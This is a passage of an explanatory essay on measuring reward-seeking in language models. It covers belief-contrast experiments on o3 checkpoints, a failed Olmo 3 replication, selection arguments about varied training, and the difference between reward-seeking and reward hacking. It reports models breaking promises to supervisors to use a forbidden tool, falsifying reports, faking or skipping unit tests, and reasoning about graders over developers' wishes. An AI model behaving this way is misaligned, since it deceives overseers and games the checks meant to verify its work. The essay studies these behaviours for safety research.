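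The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks, where some grader gaps barely changed or fell slightly. The team doesn't know why. The models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks, or the tasks may have prompted less reward-seeking in the first place.

The next experiment tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The documents described situations in which a rule blocks a task, and an agent can either break the rule secretly or admit failure. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the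 promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the belief from honesty to completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

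The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, whereas learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. The difference between the rates under the two sets of documents is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

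In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, but it at least shows that the model could recall both preferences and still follow the grader's.

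The team considered other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall them. They found that none explained the trend. The more serious limitation is that all four checkpoints come from one run of one model family.

### An attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3

That limitation matters more now that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, has tried to replicate the effect and did not find it. vigji did the work during a course, using Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The model suits this purpose well because Ai2 releases the whole development process, including the training data, as described in its *Olmo 3* announcement, so anyone can compare copies from before and after training with a verifier.

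Differences between the two training runs could explain the two results. OpenAI's was a large run aimed at a frontier model's capabilities, and Højmark and colleagues compared several stages within it. Ai2 began training Olmo 3 with a verifier only after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. If reward-seeking takes a lot of reinforcement learning to develop, Olmo 3 may not have had enough.

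Some evidence from other Olmo experiments fits this explanation. Ai2 later continued training the 32-billion-parameter model in the same way, on the same data, for roughly three more weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the extra training roughly doubled how often the model said it might be taking part in an evaluation. In the logic puzzles with a weak verifier, Olmo 3.1 took a few shortcuts and Olmo 3 took none. Olmo 3's behaviour was therefore probably still changing when its training stopped, and Olmo 3.1 would be a sensible model to test next.

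Remarks about evaluation are not the same as reward-seeking, though. They also became more common during supervised fine-tuning and then fell sharply during preference training with DPO, before any training with the verifier. DPO could have suppressed reward-seeking in a similar way. If so, the order of the training stages would matter as well as the amount of reinforcement learning.

A failure to find the effect may also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. A null result in the ordinary Olmo 3 would be much more convincing with a positive control, in which the same documents produced a large gap in an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader.

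For now, the Olmo result counts against the idea that any training with a verifier produces measurable reward-seeking. It is much weaker evidence against the o3 result, because the two runs differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Why variety in training might make it worse

When an agent has learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, the usual remedy is to vary the coin's position in training, so that running right no longer reliably earns reward. But pleasing the grader earns reward in every environment that has one, and some recent work on how training selects behaviour suggests that varying the environment could even help that behaviour spread.

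This work borrows from evolutionary biology. Suppose that $s$ measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and that one step of training multiplies the output's probability by $w$. The Price equation then splits the change in the average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar s = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb E[w\, \Delta s]$$

The first part is selection, in which outputs with the trait become more or less common. The second is transmission, in which the same output comes to show the trait more or less strongly, as can happen when the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activity. If training multiplies probabilities in line with reward, then for a trait that is either present or absent, the selection part reduces to the formula for how preference training amplifies sycophancy.

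*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this account on features of a model's internal activity during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The researchers held each answer's feature scores fixed, so only selection could change the averages. The equation described the changes accurately, as expected of something close to an accounting identity. The more interesting result is that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became more or less common, although the size and course of the change varied.

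*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar ideas to a full-scale model. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much advantage the reward function gave them, which worked better than using prevalence alone. They also fitted a single learning constant on one run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. These predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

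Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research measure such pressures with a framework they call trait selection decomposition, which they checked on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a run divides 1,000 units of training evenly among its environments, and each unit multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. A trick that works in only one environment starts out 150 times as common there as reward-seeking. With a single environment, both strategies benefit from all 1,000 units, so the trick stays 150 times as common. With 100 environments, the trick benefits from only ten units, while reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000 if what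 the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. Reward-seeking then ends up about 126 times as common as the trick.

The whole effect depends on transfer, because if nothing carries over between environments, reward-seeking also gets just ten units in each one and the trick keeps its lead.

*Physics of RL* had explored this question earlier with the toy model from the discussion of varied training. In that model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the environment, and both routes improve with use. Even in a single environment, reward-seeking can win, either because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. With many environments, *Physics of RL* finds something like a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight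 line on a log-log plot. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer would therefore multiply the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

One objection in the comments is that reasoning about reward takes extra work. If a model still needs the local skill to produce what the grader rewards, thinking about the grader may add nothing, and training would do better to improve the skill directly. This seems right for multiplication, where knowing that the grader rewards the correct product doesn't help the model find it. The objection is less convincing when what the grader rewards is hard to guess from the task, as with coding style or the tone of an essay.

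If these arguments are right, developers who train on a wide range of tasks to remove narrow exploits may select for a model that attends to the grader. Such a model will do well when tested on an equally wide range of tasks with a sound grader, because it behaves as intended wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The first half of this argument is a prediction, while the second follows from the definition of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured the effect of more reinforcement learning, but their checkpoints did not isolate the effect of making it more varied, and the scaling law comes from simulations. The closest measurement is the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, in which varying the problems suppressed only the wrong answers that the problems did not share. The tiny model in that experiment had no concept of a grader, so the result supports the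 general mechanism but not the prediction about reward-seeking. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same compute for each, and compare their grader gaps.

Even if variety favours general strategies, the one that training favours need not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model with one of the other motives might not show a large grader gap.

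### A disposition is not an exploit

Suppose now that designers have a strange, high-scoring behaviour in front of them and find that the model has a large grader gap. This doesn't settle whether the behaviour is an exploit. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the grader gap, gives an example of each combination:

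| | Unintended action | Intended action |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about reward** | A model fakes passing unit tests because it concludes that this will score higher | A model considers faking the tests but expects graders to catch it, so it solves the task |
| **Does not reason about reward** | The racing boat circles in the lagoon | A model solves the task without thinking about its score |

The grader gap concerns the rows of this table, not the columns that the designers are asking about. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91 per cent of attempts. None of these kept promises was a channel exploit, but the model would probably have broken many of them under the other belief.

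The opposite mistake is also possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's blog post, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped. The model may do this out of habit, without reasoning about how the tests affect its reward. Its grader gap could then be close to zero, even though skipping the tests is still an exploit.

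Designers could apply the method to the behaviour itself by fine-tuning one copy of the model to believe that the grader penalises the behaviour while users want it, and a second copy to believe the reverse. If only the second copy showed the behaviour, they would know that it depended on the model's view of the grader. They would still have to decide whether the behaviour achieved what they wanted. They would also be relying on fine-tuned copies and assuming that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly enough to confirm that assumption.

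A large gap does give designers a reason to assign a higher starting probability to a channel exploit, since a model that follows the grader against its developers' wishes is likely to use whatever flaws it notices. The method may be most useful during training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could be an early sign that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended, which would give developers a reason to inspect the reward channel. They have not yet tested whether the gap rises early enough to be useful. In the forum discussion, one of them expects that training on fake documents may stop working as models get better at noticing which of their beliefs are false.
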